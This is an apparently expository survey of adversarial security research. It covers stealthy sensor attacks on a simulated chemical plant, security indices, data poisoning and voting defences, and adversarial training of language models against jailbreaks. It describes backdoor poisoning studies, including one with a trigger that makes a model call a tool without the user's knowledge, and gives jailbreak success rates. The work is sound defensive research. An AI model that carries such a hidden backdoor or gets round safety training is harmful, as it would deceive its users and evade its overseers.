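Ghafouri and colleagues tested their alarms on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have used as a benchmark since 1993. The plant produces two liquids and has 41 measurements and 12 control settings. Six safety limits depend on five critical sensors. Three measure the reactor's pressure, temperature and liquid level, and two measure the liquid levels in the separator and the product stripper downstream. In one simulated attack, false readings drove the reactor's pressure past its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours.

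The training data for the alarms covered 72 hours of simulated normal operation from each of 20 starting states, about 7.5 million values in total. Each critical sensor had its own alarm, which predicted the sensor's reading from the 36 noncritical sensors and nine control signals. The noncritical sensors had no alarms, so a false reading from one of them could set off an alarm only by making a critical sensor's reading look wrong.

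The attacker could shift the stripper level the most and the reactor temperature the least. Neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they tended to allow larger shifts, often much larger. The true difference may be greater, because the search for attacks on the neural networks may have missed the worst ones. Averaging the two predictions also allowed larger shifts than using linear regression alone. However, the neural networks were tiny by today's standards, with two to four hidden layers of 10 to 20 neurons each.

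The threshold algorithm began by lowering the threshold for the stripper level and raising the one for the reactor temperature. By the end, it had greatly reduced the worst hidden shift without increasing total false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the algorithm only with linear regression, so they did not show whether better thresholds could make up for the weakness of the neural networks.

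They aimed for an average of one hour between false alarms, or 24 a day. Operators who get so many may stop checking them. The model doesn't include this risk, since it assumes the attacker must avoid every alarm.

Avoiding every alarm may not be the attacker's best plan, either. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) simulated attacks on traffic signals and counted the vehicles held up before the alarm sounded. Large attacks set off the alarm sooner but still held up more vehicles in total, so the attacker gained essentially nothing from stealth. If the pressure in a chemical plant takes two hours to become dangerous, operators may have time to respond to an alarm. In a faster process, a defender who considers only attacks that set off no alarm could miss the most damaging one.

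### Newer alarms

The Tennessee-Eastman process is still a benchmark. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it to study plants that switch between products, where a single model of normal operation can perform much worse. The proposed alarm learns what is normal for each product separately.

Some newer alarms don't need a model built for a specific plant. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses TimesFM, a general forecasting model, to predict a system's readings. In a simulated linear system, TimesFM detected an attack designed to evade a conventional alarm. An operator who adds a second kind of alarm may therefore catch attackers who planned to evade only the first. Ghafouri and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows every alarm in use. The TimesFM study separately covers an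 attacker who can query the forecasting model and tries to evade both alarms.

Other work builds the attacker into the design. *ARTA* (2026) trains an alarm together with an adversary that may corrupt only a small part of the data, so the predictions adapt, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues adjusted only the thresholds. On a general benchmark of time series, this alarm performed better than its competitors as noise increased, but random noise is an easier test than an attacker who has studied the alarm. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (2025) calculates the worst attack on a given number of sensors and uses the result to choose settings that protect a learned estimator. This doesn't require a statistical model of the sensor data.

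Noise still limits which attacks an alarm can detect. The alarm in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) had an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT, a water treatment testbed, and 0.615 on WADI, a water distribution testbed. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms raised by real attacks. Three of the 15 attacks on WADI changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise, which makes them very hard to detect without training on examples of attacks.

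Accuracy on ordinary data remains a poor guide to security. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found this for alarms whose training data had been altered, whereas the attacks in the Tennessee-Eastman experiment falsified live readings.

A defender can also keep some sensors out of the attacker's reach. In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026), the attacker knows the system, the controller and the alarm threshold, but the defender has secure sensors to check the others against. Operators can secure a sensor by encrypting and authenticating its signal or by protecting it physically. They can rarely afford to secure every sensor, so they need to know which to secure first.

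### The security index

The security index of a reading is the smallest number of sensors an attacker must alter together to change that reading undetected. *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks* (Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson, 2010) introduced it for the measurements that a power grid's control centre receives.

In the pipe example, the two feeds carry flows x₁ and x₂, so the main meter reads x₁ + x₂. We add a fourth meter, which measures the flow x₃ in an unconnected pipe. The readings look normal whenever they match some possible set of flows.

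| Reading | Smallest sets that can change together undetected | Security index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ and x₂, or x₁ and x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₂ | x₂ and x₁, or x₂ and x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ and either feed | 2 |
| x₃ | x₃ alone | 1 |

In general, let H be the matrix that turns the true state of the system into sensor readings. To make the state appear to have changed by c, the attacker must change the readings by Hc. The index of reading k is the smallest number of non-zero entries Hc can have when its kth entry is 1. In the example, Hc = (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂, c₃). Setting c₁ to 1 and the other entries of c to zero gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which changes two readings.

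The index shows when lowering the alarm thresholds stops helping. If the predictions are linear and an attacker can change a set of readings without changing any gap, making those changes ten times as large won't affect the gaps either. Lowering the threshold on the first meter from 2 to 1 halves what an attacker can do with that meter alone, but it doesn't constrain an attacker who also controls the main meter. Only a limit on how far each reading can move would do that.

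Ordinary measures of redundancy don't predict the index. In a small grid with five measurements, Sandberg and colleagues found indices of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The control centre used four measurements to estimate the power flow at the first location, but an attacker would need to alter only two. On a larger test grid with 54 measurements, redundancy predicted the total size of the changes an attacker had to make, but was a poor guide to how many sensors they had to alter.

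Computing the index is NP-hard in general. *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) presents an efficient exact method for grids where sensors measure the flow on every line and the power entering or leaving at every node. With fewer measurements, the same method gives a good approximation.

Computing the index also usually requires an accurate model of the system. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, compute it from recorded control signals and sensor readings instead. They prove that this method gives the exact index for a linear system if the recordings are long enough and the control signals vary enough to reveal how the system responds. Their version also counts the control signals an attacker would have to alter. The proof assumes noise-free recordings, which no real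 plant can provide, and they leave noisy data to future work.

Even an exact index can go out of date. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) warn that the index can change drastically when the system changes, for example when a small local network disconnects from a power grid.

Detecting an attack is also easier than undoing it. *Linear system security* (2017) considers a system with seven sensors in which any undetected attack must alter at least five, but altering three can stop the defender from recovering the true readings. Two possible states may differ in only five readings, and if the attacker changes three of those five to match the false state, that state agrees with more sensors than the true one does.

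### Which sensors to protect

A low index means that a reading is easy to change undetected, but the change may do no harm. Anand and colleagues therefore separate the damage an undetected attack can do from the number of components it requires. They treat attacks that need fewer components as more likely. This is only a rough guide, because two exposed sensors may be easier to reach than one in a locked room.

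Suppose the controller in the pipe example acts only on the first feed's reading, x₁. The true value is 30, the meter can't report less than zero, and the alarm threshold is 2. The worst hidden reduction in x₁ depends on which meters the defender has protected:

| Protected meters | Attacker controls one meter | Attacker controls two meters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 30 |
| First feed | 0 | 0 |
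| Second feed | 2 | 30 |
| Main pipe | 2 | 30 |
| Second feed and main pipe | 2 | 2 |
| Unconnected pipe | 2 | 30 |

An attacker who controls only the first meter, which matters for safety, can hide a shift of just 2. Controlling only the main meter, which has no direct effect on safety, achieves nothing. Controlling both lets the attacker hide a shift of 30. If the reduction in x₁ measures the defender's loss, the compromise values in these three cases are 2, 0 and 30. The unconnected meter has the lowest security index, but controlling it does not help the attacker.

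The best choice is to protect the first meter. If it can't be protected, perhaps because it is too old to support encryption, protecting both the second meter and the main meter reduces the worst shift to 2. Protecting only one of them does not help, since the attacker can use the other. An operator can also add sensors, and Anand and colleagues note that even unprotected sensors can raise the index. For example, a second meter on the unconnected pipe would raise the index of x₃ from 1 to 2.

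In the Tennessee-Eastman experiment, Ghafouri and colleagues call the stripper level the most critical sensor because the attacker can shift its reading furthest. They don't measure how much harm each shift would cause, and a small error in reactor pressure might be more dangerous than a large one in the stripper level. The ranking also doesn't show which of the other 36 sensors would help an attacker hide the change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how useful it would be to harden any of the sensors.

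An alarm may also monitor a sensor far from the quantity that the plant needs to control. Anand and colleagues simulated seven connected water tanks, with an alarm on tank 1 and a target level for tank 6. A false control signal moved the level in tank 6 well away from its target while keeping the readings in tank 1 below the alarm threshold.

For some large networks, simple scores can help with this choice. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (2026) studies systems whose quantities never become negative, such as water levels in tanks. Under certain conditions, the worst hidden damage depends on two centrality scores, one for the impact of an attack and one for how well a monitor can detect it. Unlike the connectivity score that failed in the three-line town, these scores account for how disturbances spread through the system. In simulations on random networks,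 a quick rule based on them placed monitors slightly less efficiently than the optimum, and a small increase in the budget made up the difference.

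## Models trained on data an attacker can change

The attacker at the chemical plant falsified live readings but couldn't change the data that had trained the alarms. Spam filters, credit scores and language models often learn from data that outsiders supply, so an attacker may be able to change the training examples as well as later inputs. The two attacks differ in their order of moves and in the best defences against them.

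### Changing the inputs to a finished model

In a Stackelberg prediction game, which Brückner and Scheffer studied in 2011, the defender commits to a model, and the attacker then alters the inputs to get the prediction it wants. Spammers facing an unchanging filter play this game. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve a version with squared errors:

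minimise over w: Σ (w·x̂ᵢ − yᵢ)², where each x̂ᵢ minimises (w·x̂ᵢ − zᵢ)² + γ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The model is a list of weights w. For case i, xᵢ holds the true features, x̂ᵢ holds the altered ones, yᵢ is the correct answer, and zᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. A higher γ penalizes the attacker more for altering features.

Suppose a score should equal a single measurement. The attacker's true measurement is 10, it wants a score of 30, and γ is 1. If the defender uses a weight of 1, the attacker reports 20 and gets a score of 20, because the added penalty for a larger lie would outweigh the gain. A defender who foresees this uses a weight of 1/2. The attacker still reports 20, but the score is now 10, which is correct. But an honest person with a measurement of 10 would get a score of only 5, so the defence depends on knowing who will lie and what they want.

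In general, the attacker's best response moves the prediction to (w·xᵢ + αzᵢ)/(1 + α), where α = w·w/γ, so larger weights bring the prediction closer to the attacker's target. Substituting this formula leaves a single minimisation over w, but it isn't convex, and two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. The version with squared errors is an exception. Researchers found in 2022 that replacing w and α with 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and (α − 1)/(α + 1) turns it into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. In the example, the new variables are 0.8 and −0.6, whose squares sum to 1.

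The algorithm of Wei and colleagues alternates between solving the least-squares problem without the sphere and moving the answer to the nearest point on the sphere, with a correction that gradually brings the two answers together. They prove that it reaches the best solution overall if a tuning parameter is large enough. On an artificial problem with 15,000 examples and 30,000 features, nearly all of them zero, it took 0.68 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.35 seconds for the best earlier iterative method and 342 seconds for an older exact method. With 90,000 examples, the earlier iterative method was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new algorithm took 9.0. The algorithm handles only linear models with squared errors, so it can't yet solve the game for a neural network.

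The defender must also know what each attacker wants. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, study a leader who has to learn this from context, such as a company that releases an AI model before users find harmful uses for it. If an adversary chooses both the contexts and the attackers, with no restriction on how they are related, the leader's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But the leader can sometimes learn to play optimally without reliably identifying the attacker. Balcan and colleagues construct a game where this is possible even though no method can limit the number of wrong guesses about the attacker's type. Confusing two types does little harm if nearly the same commitment works against both.

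### Changing the training data

In data poisoning, the attacker moves before the model exists:

maximise over D′ in A(D, k): Loss(w(D′)), where w(D′) minimises the training error on D′.

D is the clean data, and A(D, k) is the set of all versions of D with at most k altered examples. The attacker now moves first, and the learner responds. Wei and colleagues also call their altered inputs training data, but in their equations the attacker sees the model before altering the inputs, so a defence designed for their game may not help here.

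Moving second gives the defender some advantages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the attacker must choose its examples first, while the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards.

In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulate an attacker who adds or deletes links in a social network to hide certain people from software that groups its members. The defender tries to repair the network before running the software. An attacker who ignores the repair makes the most effective changes, but these are easy to detect and undo. One who plans for the repair makes subtler changes that still work fairly well after it. Testing a defence against only the first kind of attacker therefore overstates how well it works.

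### The mean and the median

The learning rule can determine which data source is critical. Suppose a model learns one number, such as the usual price of a product, from five sources that report 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 12. If an attacker changes the 14 to 1,014, the mean rises to 212, but the median stays at 12. Changing the 10 to 1,000 instead moves the median, but only to 13.

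Now suppose the attacker wants the estimate to be as high as possible, and no source can report more than 1,000.

| Sources the attacker controls | Highest mean | Highest median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 209.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 210 | 13 |
| 13 and 14 | 406.6 | 12 |
| 10 and 11 | 407.8 | 14 |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 605.4 | 1,000 |

If the defender's loss is the rise above 12, all five sources are almost equally critical with the mean. The median protects the defender well against a minority of bad sources. The two highest sources have a compromise value of zero, even together, because they are already above the median. But the median gives no protection against a bad majority, and the three lowest sources have a combined compromise value of 988, which is higher than with the mean.

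This also makes hardening all or nothing. If the attacker can control any three sources, hardening only one or two doesn't help, because at least three remain open to attack and the median can still reach 1,000. Hardening the three lowest reduces the loss to zero. Under the mean, the attacker could still raise the estimate to 406.6 with the same three hardened.

Even without an attacker, the median can miss a real event that only one source detects. If the five sources are thermometers in a warehouse and a fire starts next to one of them, the mean rises but the median hardly changes.

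### Voting by separately trained models

A classifier can get similar protection from partition voting. The defender splits the training data into, say, 50 separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose they vote 35 to 15 that a message is spam. Each altered example belongs to only one part, so it can flip at most one vote. Nine alterations could narrow the vote to 26 to 24 without changing the result, but a tenth could produce a tie. Each flipped vote narrows the lead by two, so the result is safe if the number of alterations is less than half the lead.

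The guarantee holds whichever examples the attacker alters and whatever it puts in them, so the defender can make the result more robust without protecting any particular source. But the method of splitting the data matters, because an edit that moved an example from one part to another would change two training sets and might flip two votes.

The protection also varies between messages. A vote of 27 to 23 is safe against only one alteration. Using more parts gives the defender more votes, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which tends to make the votes closer.

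### Number or share

When reports are averaged, a bad source matters less as the number of sources grows. Raising one report by 1,000 moves the mean of five sources by 200, but the mean of 5,000 sources by only 0.2. Earlier studies of poisoned language models made a similar assumption by giving the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data. Even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

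Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

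Smaller experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues continued the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with 0.1 to 5 per cent of the data altered, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many altered examples the model was trained on. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One plausible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. In one experiment, however, training only on clean text after the attack slowly weakened the backdoor.

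A source's share of the data is therefore a poor guide to how critical it is. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27 per cent of one common training set. That 0.27 per cent is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to compromise the 13-billion-parameter models.

Later work supports the view that the number of altered examples matters more than their share of the data, but 250 isn't a universal threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, testing a backdoor that makes the model use a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 altered examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The share affected how easy the backdoor was to detect,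 because the model needed enough clean examples to learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that making a model produce gibberish is a simple goal, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the most advanced ones. Souly and colleagues' result makes poisoning more plausible, but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests this in models with up to 4 billion parameters, measuring attack success after the initial training and again after each of three later stages.

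Partition voting can't easily guarantee safety against 250 altered documents. With 50 models, even a unanimous vote guarantees the outcome against only 24 altered documents. Guaranteeing it against 250 would take at least 501 models. If those models split the 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the study's largest model, each would get about 0.5 billion. At the study's standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters.

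The guarantee may be far too pessimistic, since it assumes that a single document can flip a model's vote. If flipping the vote of each of 50 models also took about 250 altered documents, the attacker would have to place about 6,500 of them in the right parts to win a majority. But those models would have about 260 million parameters each, fewer than any that Souly and colleagues trained, so the number of documents needed to flip their votes is unknown.

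### Training a language model against an attacker

A company that releases a language model faces the prediction game again, because the model is fixed while users look for prompts that make it give harmful answers. Several research groups try to prepare for this by training the model against an attacker that also learns.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the defender responds. Another model judges the responses and rewards the defender for responding safely, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

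They prove that a defender in a Nash equilibrium of the idealised zero-sum game is safe against every prompt. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt, for which it scores −1. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender would always score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by always refusing, so it would gain by changing its strategy, and the two sides would not be in equilibrium.

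This argument is weaker when the defender's responses are partly random. Suppose the defender responds to a prompt helpfully 60 per cent of the time, for a reward of 1, and dangerously 40 per cent of the time, for −1. The average reward, 0.2, is better than refusing, so the proof doesn't rule out this mix for a prompt that the attacker has no reason to send. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every response the defender might give is then safe, provided a safe fallback always exists. Both proofs define "safe" by the judge's score, so neither covers harm that the judge misses.

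In practice, Self-RedTeam reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them. On the difficult prompts in WildJailbreak, a public test set, the rate of harmful responses fell from 86.4 to 48.9 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, and from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Liu and colleagues also tested whether it helped for the attacker to keep learning. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a fixed set of attacks reduced the rate from 74.2 to 50.5 per cent, while training against a learning attacker reduced it to 37.2 per cent.

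Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about real attacks. Their attacker gains only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. They also use separate models for the two roles, and their judge compares two responses instead of scoring each one alone. They generate the training responses with a running average of recent versions of the model, which makes training more stable.

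They then tested the method without some of these features. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three sets of adversarial prompts.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| Full new method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
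| Judge scores one response at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of recent versions | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The learning attacker helped, but the judge and the averaging mattered more. A developer protecting the training process therefore has good reason to check the judge before improving the attacker. But these figures measure the effect of weakening or removing a component, and an attacker who controlled the judge could do more harm.

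The training made the models safer, but it also made them answer fewer of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that were worded to look harmful. The rate fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent for the Llama model that Paulus and colleagues trained, and from 100 to 94.4 per cent for the Qwen model.

### Whether training reaches equilibrium

The safety proofs describe an equilibrium but don't show that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Wen and colleagues write that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training each side in turn while the other stays fixed.

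Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each model's responses to different prompts can be set independently, which isn't possible in a real neural network. Even at this equilibrium, any harmful response that the original model might have given keeps some probability, although it can be tiny, because the training objective penalises the defender for moving away from the original model.

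A defender's success against the opponent it trained with is weak evidence that the two have reached an equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender in Self-RedTeam gave harmless responses nearly 100 per cent of the time. But the five models Liu and colleagues trained still gave harmful responses to between 21 and 54 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of training settles into a "shallow equilibrium", in which the attacker keeps reusing a few tricks that work and the defender forgets how to handle older ones. This is the opposite of the problem in Deng and colleagues' game, where the defender lost out because it gave old rounds too much weight.

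DACE gives the attacker a bonus for trying neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. It also stores successful attacks to reuse in training. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, DACE estimates its chance of success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), so an attack with one success and no failures starts at 2/3. Each round, DACE shrinks both counts by 10 per cent, because the defender has changed and old results are weaker evidence of how it will respond. It then favours attacks that seem dangerous, but sometimes retries those with little recent evidence.

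If an attacker and a defender were in equilibrium, no other attacker could do better against that defender than the one it trained with. Yu and colleagues tested this by pairing attackers with defenders from different systems, using 600 harmful requests. The MAGIC attacker succeeded against its own defender 3.8 per cent of the time, but the DACE attacker succeeded against the same defender 16.3 per cent of the time. The MAGIC defender had become good at stopping an attacker that training had weakened. Against four models that neither attacker had trained with, the MAGIC attacker averaged 14.3 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent for the same kind of attacker before any training.

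DACE does better, but it doesn't seem to reach equilibrium either. Its attacker succeeded against its own defender 5.3 per cent of the time, while an untrained attacker succeeded 10.3 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker's reward in training also included the bonus for variety, and a different judge scored the test.

The improvement also shrinks as the attacks become less like those in training. The next table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attacker that none of the defenders had trained against. The last column covers attacks spread over several messages.

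| Defender | WildJailbreak | AutoDAN-Turbo | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 75.0 | 94.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 54.7 | 85.4 |
| DACE | 6.8 | 42.8 | 79.1 |

In the last column, a harmful request counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. The share of individual strategies that worked fell from 50.7 per cent for the original model to 37.5 per cent for DACE. DACE trains on a game in which the attacker sends one prompt and the defender responds once. That game does not include attacks over several messages, so even an exact equilibrium of it would guarantee nothing against an attacker who can continue the conversation.

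## Detecting an intruder the defender cannot see

The operator of a company network may not know whether an attacker is present, whereas a language model receives every prompt an attacker sends. The operator sees security alerts, but ordinary users set off many of them. Reacting to every alert disrupts the service, while ignoring them gives an intruder time to spread. The operator has to act on a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to states of the system that it cannot see.

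### A game in which only the attacker sees the state

A partially observed stochastic game runs over many steps. The state changes partly by chance, and at least one player sees only signals of it. In the one-sided version, the attacker sees everything and the defender sees only the signals. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019), in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by:

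- a set of states, such as "no intrusion" and "intrusion"
- a set of actions for the defender and another for the attacker
- a set of signals
- T(o, s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the state changes from s to s′ and the defender receives signal o, when the defender plays a₁ and the attacker plays a₂
- R(s, a₁, a₂), the defender's reward for the step, which is also the attacker's loss
- a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much
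- the defender's initial belief about the state.

Both players choose their actions at the same time in each step. The attacker knows the state, all past signals and all past actions, so it has to guess only the defender's current action.

Assuming that the intruder sees everything is cautious, because defenders seldom know how much an intruder has found out. It also makes the game much easier to solve. If neither side could see everything, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, then beliefs about those, and so on.

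### Updating a belief

Suppose there is an intruder on 10 per cent of nights. An alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if there is an intruder and 0.1 if there isn't. Out of 1,000 nights, it sounds on 80 of the 100 nights with an intruder and on 90 of the other 900. An alarm therefore raises the defender's belief in an intrusion from 0.10 to 80/170, or 0.47. The alarm stays silent on 20 nights with an intruder and 810 without one, so silence lowers the belief to 20/830, or 0.024.

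In a game with many steps, the defender also has to allow for what the attacker may have done since the last signal. If Z(o | s′) is the probability of signal o in state s′, T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability of moving to s′, and π₂ is the attacker's strategy, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′) · Σ b(s) · π₂(a₂ | s, b) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over all previous states s and attacker actions a₂. The results are then scaled to add up to 1. For example, if an attacker who is still outside breaks in with probability 0.05 each night, a belief of 0.024 after a silent night rises to 0.073 before the next signal arrives.

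The defender therefore needs an estimate of the attacker's strategy as well as an accurate description of the alarm. The defender can get this estimate by solving the game, which gives the strategy of an attacker who plays as well as possible.

### The value of an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it can change what the defender does. Suppose shutting down the network for a night causes a loss of 1 and always stops an intrusion. The table shows how the defender's average loss per night depends on the loss from a missed intrusion. In the last column, the attacker has cut the alarm's wire, so it never sounds, but the defender still trusts it.

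| Cost of a missed intrusion | No alarm | Working alarm | Dead alarm the defender trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a missed intrusion causes a loss of 20, a defender without an alarm shuts down the network every night. A working alarm lets the defender keep the network open on silent nights, which reduces the loss to 0.57. But if the alarm is broken, a defender who trusts it takes every silent night as evidence of safety, never shuts down the network, and loses twice as much as a defender without an alarm.

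At a cost of 5, the defender would have kept the network open even if it had no alarm, so trusting a dead alarm does no further harm. At a cost of 50, a belief of only 0.024 is enough for the defender to shut the network, so the alarm doesn't change its decision.

A defender who knows that the alarm does not work can ignore it and lose no more than with no alarm. The alarm's compromise values, which assume that both sides play their best, are 0.23, 0.43 and 0 in the three rows. In the middle row, a defender who wrongly trusts the alarm loses a further 1.00.

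At a cost of 20, the defender should shut the network even on silent nights if it thinks there is more than about a 30 per cent chance that the alarm is dead. False alarms can help it judge, because a working alarm has only a 4 per cent chance of staying silent for 30 nights without an intruder. A month of silence should therefore arouse suspicion. A cleverer attacker would avoid this suspicion by suppressing the real alarms and letting the false ones through.

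### Searching over beliefs

Over many steps, the defender has to consider how each action will affect later rewards and signals. Let V(b) be the highest average total reward it can guarantee when its belief is b. Then

V(b) = min over π₂, max over π₁ of { E[R] + γ Σ Pr(a₁, o) · V(b′) },

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' strategies for the current step and b′ is the updated belief after action a₁ and signal o. The difficulty is that V appears on both sides and there are infinitely many beliefs.

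Heuristic search value iteration, which Horák and colleagues build on, keeps a lower and an upper bound on V. It starts from the initial belief and solves the current step as a linear program, using the bounds to estimate the value of later steps. It then moves to the next belief where the gap between the bounds matters most and repeats the process, tightening both bounds at each belief it visits. It allows wider gaps at later steps, because discounting makes errors there less important, and stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough.

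The search can also use each result at other beliefs because V is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. In the alarm example with a cost of 20, if we ignore later nights and further signals, shutting the network gives −1 and keeping it open gives −20b, where b is the probability of an intrusion. V(b) is the higher of these two values.

Suppose the search has established only that shutting the network gives −1, and that V is 0 at belief 0 and −1 at belief 0.10. At belief 0.02, V must lie between −1 and −0.2, the height of the line joining the two known points. Solving the decision there gives −0.4. The solution also shows that keeping the network open gives −20b at any belief b, which raises the lower bound for every belief below 0.05.

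### When the defender must commit first

*The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) studies a defender who commits to a mixed strategy in each step before the attacker moves. The players see each other's actions at the end of the step. For a single step, a linear program still gives the best commitment, and announcing it does not hurt the defender, as in other zero-sum games.

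In one example, the game has two states and each player has two actions. The defender's best odds depend on the probability it assigns to state 1.

| Belief in state 1 | Probability of the defender's first action | Attacker's gain in state 1 | Attacker's gain in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.29 | 0 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 4.67 |
| Above 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.43 | 6.57 |

An attacker who knows that the game is in state 1 wants the defender to think this unlikely. When the defender's belief that the game is in state 1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the attacker's gain falls from 5.33 to 3.43. Since the defender sees the attacker's actions, an attacker who always takes the best action for the true state may reveal that state.

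Zheng and colleagues let the attacker give up a small amount in each step to hide what it knows. They also assume that the defender updates its belief about the state only from signals, not from the attacker's actions. This assumption makes the game solvable, but a real defender would have good reason to use those actions as evidence.

Over several steps, the defender's value can jump as its belief changes, so standard methods that rely on a smooth or convex value no longer work. Zheng and colleagues instead divide the possible beliefs into regions and solve each one separately. In the worst case, the number of regions grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions for each player and two signals, the exponent in their bound is 8 for one step, 64 for two and 512 for three.

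### Honeypots on a network

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a useful part of a network but reports anyone who touches it. In the game of Horák and colleagues, an attacker starts at one computer and tries to reach a target with as little effort as possible. In each step, the attacker chooses a route from any computer it controls, while the defender hides a honeypot on one link. Crossing that link takes the attacker extra effort and lets the defender detect the attacker. The attacker keeps the computers it has taken and can choose a new route, but the defender can also move the honeypot. The defender's reward is the attacker's total effort.

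A network with three computers shows why the honeypot should move. The attacker starts at computer 1 and wants to reach computer 3, either directly or through computer 2. The costs below follow the formula Horák and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Link | Normal cost | Cost with a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 6 |

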